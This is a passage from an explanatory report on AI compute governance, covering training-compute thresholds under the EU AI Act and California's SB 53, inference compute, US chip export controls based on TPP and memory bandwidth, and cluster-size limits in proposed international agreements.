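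Hooker also objects that thresholds based only on training compute miss other sources of capability, such as optimisation techniques and better data. Erben and colleagues reply that regulators should adjust the threshold when such improvements let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Hooker also argues that the chosen numbers have no clear scientific basis and that fixed numbers go out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* largely concedes both points and proposes using the threshold to find the ten to twenty most advanced models at any time, and reviewing it twice a year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, also argues that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

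### The review of the EU threshold

The AI Act allows the Commission to change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10²⁶, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ by dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who often warns about the technology's risks, also supported a revision. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. But in April, *AI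 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey from September, still lists 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about a year and a half of growth. Overestimating utilisation by a factor of two has the same effect as halving the threshold, or about six months of growth. Such an error matters to a developer near the threshold, but an outdated threshold soon misclassifies more models than poor estimates do.

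### Compute used after training

Recent criticism focuses on compute used after training. A model can often give better answers by reasoning for longer or by writing many answers and picking the best, which uses more compute per question. None of the thresholds that Ansari compares includes this compute. Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perhaps match one trained with 10²⁶ in this way, though these numbers are illustrative, not measured.

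Ansari still considers the thresholds useful as a first filter. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work the survey summarises, describe three other ways around them: a developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, or expand a model already trained. The EU guidelines partly cover these methods, because a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute that went into them. The guidelines have no equivalent rule for compute that people use after release.

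*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that, with many current techniques, this way of improving a model stops raising performance at some point, however much compute one adds. The paper suggests two thresholds. One would cover all models whose main training run took more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The other would be lower, for example 10²⁴, and would cover models with extra training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. Regulators could apply both before a model's release, without knowing how people will use it.

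*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure instead:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute per use)

The weights a and b would have to come from data. If they were equal, ten times as much compute per use would make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The paper calls the measure imperfect. It would also be hard to write into law, because compute per use isn't fixed for a given model. The same model can write one short answer or reason for hours, and if anyone can download it, its developer can't control which.

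Counting this compute would also make the mismatch between FLOP and time matter much more. By the roofline estimate in the previous section, a 72-billion-parameter model that generates one answer at a time uses only about 0.4 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200. A company that converted its GPU-hours into FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation would overstate its compute by a factor of about 140. With 64 short requests at once, utilisation is about 20 percent, and the same assumption would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.5.

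Part of this problem already exists under current rules. Developers now have models write large amounts of text during training, as synthetic data and in reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and learns from the results. The EU guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is public, and SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. GPUs run much further below their peak when generating text than in the main training run, so a single utilisation figure for the whole project overstates its compute. Developers can avoid this by counting the tokens in each phase and allowing about 2 × P operations for each token the model writes and 6 × P for each token it trains on.

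## Does the mismatch affect how chips are regulated?

Export controls limit how fast a chip may be, while thresholds on training compute apply to the number of operations run. Officials have to rate a chip before anyone knows what it will be used for, so they rely on its peak speed. That rating is a poor guide to how fast the chip will run a particular program. One Nvidia chip, for example, had a low peak speed but was very good at generating text.

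### Total processing performance

The United States rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-adds per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-add is two operations, so the product of the first two factors is normally the peak FLOP/s on the chip's data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip supports several number formats, the rule uses the one that gives the highest result.

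Nvidia's B200 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16 = 36,000. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists a 4-bit peak of 9,000 trillion, which gives the same TPP (9,000 × 4). Weighting by bit length stops a manufacturer from raising the rating just by switching to shorter numbers, whereas the EU's count of training compute weights all operations equally. The newer B300 reaches 13,500 trillion in 4-bit arithmetic, a TPP of 54,000.

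A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Its use makes it harder for buyers to avoid the rules by combining many small chips. Since October 2023, the US has restricted exports to China of chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the performance density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. None of these tests includes memory bandwidth.

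### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to fit under these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 and performance density of about 2.9 are just below the cutoffs in both tests for the lower tier. But its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, higher than the H100's.

The table compares the H20 with two faster chips. The times are roofline estimates for Qwen2.5-72B, the model from the earlier examples, with 8-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic and 1,000 tokens per request.

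| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | 148 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Read a 1,000-token prompt | 973 ms | 146 ms | 146 ms |
| Write one token for one request | 18 ms | 22 ms | 15 ms |
| Write one token for each of 64 requests | 62 ms | does not fit in memory | 19 ms |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it generates a single answer about 19 percent faster because most of that time is spent reading weights from memory, which the H20 does faster. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* calls the H200 six times more powerful than the H20. That is roughly the ratio of their TPPs, but the H200 has 1.2 times the memory bandwidth.

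The H20's advantage is limited to light loads. It takes almost seven times as long as the H100 to read a prompt. With 64 requests at once, its arithmetic speed becomes the bottleneck, and the H200 is more than three times as fast. A company serving many users at once would therefore lose much more speed by using H20s than the single-answer times suggest.

### How bandwidth entered the rules

The first version of the chip controls, in October 2022, covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and a bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second on their links to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell the A800 and H800 in China by slowing down the links. The 2023 version dropped the test for link bandwidth and added one for performance density.

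Memory bandwidth became a criterion for US export controls in April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This was an instruction to one company, not a published rule. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

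On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The details followed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review an application to export a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse it, if the chip has

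- a TPP below 21,000, and
- a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

DRAM is the type of chip used for main memory. The limits are just above the specifications of existing products such as AMD's MI325X and the H200. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second for the MI325X, and 15,832 and 4,800 for the H200. The B200 exceeds both limits.

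The rule also requires the exporter to show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory to confirm the chip's specifications. The total TPP of a product exported to China may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to customers in the US. That cap still allows a lot of computing power. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that H200 exports to China could reach a million chips, which would have a combined peak of about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

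A chip just under both limits would have 81 percent of the B200's memory bandwidth but only 58 percent of its TPP. The January rule therefore allows chips that are closer to the B200 at writing answers for a few users than at training or reading prompts. The rule also does not change the definition of a controlled chip. Bandwidth affects how officials review a licence application for a chip that already needs one, so the rule by itself would not require a licence for another chip like the H20, with high bandwidth and a TPP just under 2,400.

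Exporters must also report the bandwidth of a chip's links, but the rule sets no limit on it. That could matter for chips that reach some of their memory over a link, because the rule doesn't count traffic to that memory as DRAM bandwidth if the interconnect figure already includes it. The limits may change again. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, reported in December that lawmakers were pushing to write chip curbs into the US defence bill.

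### Speed limits for clusters

Some rules and proposals set thresholds for a whole cluster of chips. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network threshold was meant to single out chips that could work together on one model, but it was easy to exceed. The network in the DeepSeek-V3 example above runs at four times that speed.

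In 16-bit arithmetic, 10²⁰ FLOP/s is about 101,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre of September 2024, Colossus 1, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and that the record has doubled every seven months since that site opened. The order did not name a number format, though, and reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 44,000 B200s in 16-bit arithmetic but only 11,000 in 4-bit. A threshold stated in TPP would avoid this ambiguity.

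Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Three of them set thresholds for the size of a cluster:

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

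Miotti et al. and Aguirre would also ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster at Miotti et al.'s speed limit would need 3.2 years for such a run at peak speed and about eight years at 40 percent utilisation, so the speed limit alone would make the run impractical at any utilisation. At Aguirre's limit, the same run would take 116 days at peak speed or 290 days at 40 percent, so an inspector would still have to check the total computation.

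A speed limit also has to be high enough that inspectors can find clusters that break it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, about the power used by 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Miotti's ban would therefore apply at about the size where satellite detection becomes unreliable, and the licensing threshold is far below that size.

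### From chip-hours to FLOP

An inspector can count chips and the hours they ran much more easily than the operations they did. Ansari rates cloud providers' billing records, which list chip-hours and chip types, as the easiest monitoring method to use today, though each provider's records cover only its own customers. Ansari also describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a legal threshold.

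To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the inspector has to assume a utilisation. Suppose a developer used 100 million H100-hours, or 50,000 chips for 83 days. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, that would be 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 20 percent utilisation it is 7 × 10²⁵, below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, and at 60 percent it is 2.1 × 10²⁶, about twice the threshold.

Peak speed still gives an upper limit on the FLOP a project could have performed, which is enough to show that smaller projects stayed below the threshold. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, and even at the 8-bit speed, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 14 million H100-hours. A developer who used fewer can't have crossed the threshold on those chips, and the inspector doesn't need to know the utilisation.

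Other records could narrow the range for larger projects. Ansari cites programs that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, from signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. Telling training from text generation would help a lot, because utilisation can be below 1 percent when a chip generates one answer at a time. But nobody has systematically tested these programs against developers who try to disguise their work. A rule could also set its threshold in chip-hours of a named chip, which would remove the conversion but penalise developers whose software uses the chips poorly.

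### Two estimates of how fast capacity is growing

The choice of measure also affects estimates of the world's computing capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in one year.

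The two figures are not directly comparable. The first is about new sales, averaged over more than two years, and measures only arithmetic speed. The second counts all chips sold to date, covers the year to mid-2026, and uses a score that also reflects memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a better comparison for the second figure, reporting that total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year.

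Capacity to run agents therefore grew about 1.8 times as much as arithmetic speed. Newer chips account for most of the difference, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. Tracking only FLOP/s would have missed more than a third of the 4.6-fold increase, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two factors add.

Longer-term estimates also suggest that memory bandwidth is growing faster than computing capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge in sales. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4- to 4.5-fold a year. Bandwidth is harder to estimate because Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together. The two chips have the same peak speed, so an estimate of computing capacity doesn't need to separate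 them, but the H200 has over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

### Several limits or one combined score

The 4.6-fold estimate is based on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li proposed as an alternative to FLOP/s in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index expresses each chip's performance as a number of GB300s, a current Nvidia chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Regulators could in principle replace TPP and the bandwidth limit with such a score. The H20 would have scored much higher relative to the H100 than it does under TPP.

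A combined score is hard to define because it must assume a typical task, and the choice of task can change how chips rank. By the roofline estimates above, a single request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer takes 2.8 seconds on the H20 and 2.3 on the H100. With a 1,000-token answer, it takes 19 seconds on the H20 and 22 on the H100. The two chips tie at about 240 answer tokens, so officials could put either one ahead by changing the assumed answer length.

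Measured capacity varies just as much with the task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the world's chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of the text. Nexithon Technologies cites tests in which Nvidia's Vera Rubin system generated 48,929 tokens per second for 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 for five. For this reason, EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, does not rank chips by a single number. Its developers say that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same".

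Regulators can set separate limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and links without choosing a typical task. A laboratory can check each figure without knowing what the buyer will run, and the January rule requires such a check. The effect of the limits depends on how they combine. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded both limits, so a manufacturer could avoid the restriction by slowing the chip's links. Under the 2026 rule, exceeding either limit brings back the presumption of refusal, so a manufacturer can't offset high bandwidth by lowering arithmetic speed.

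Separate limits can also miss new designs. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some chips, such as Groq's, keep their data in memory on the chip itself. Groq's chip can move 150 terabytes per second, against 8 for the B200, but has no high-bandwidth memory. Because the January rule counts only traffic to DRAM chips, such a design could easily pass the bandwidth test, leaving TPP as the only real limit on it. Regulators could fix this by counting on-chip memory too, but the limit would have to account for capacity as well as speed. Most chips have very fast on-chip memory, but in some it holds so little that they still generate text slowly.

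Separate limits are still better for export rules, if exceeding any one of them is enough to restrict a chip. Manufacturers and officials can check a chip against them from the hardware alone, and its rating doesn't change when software is updated or people use AI differently. A combined score suits estimates of how much work the world's chips can do, because researchers can revise the assumed task without changing anyone's legal position.
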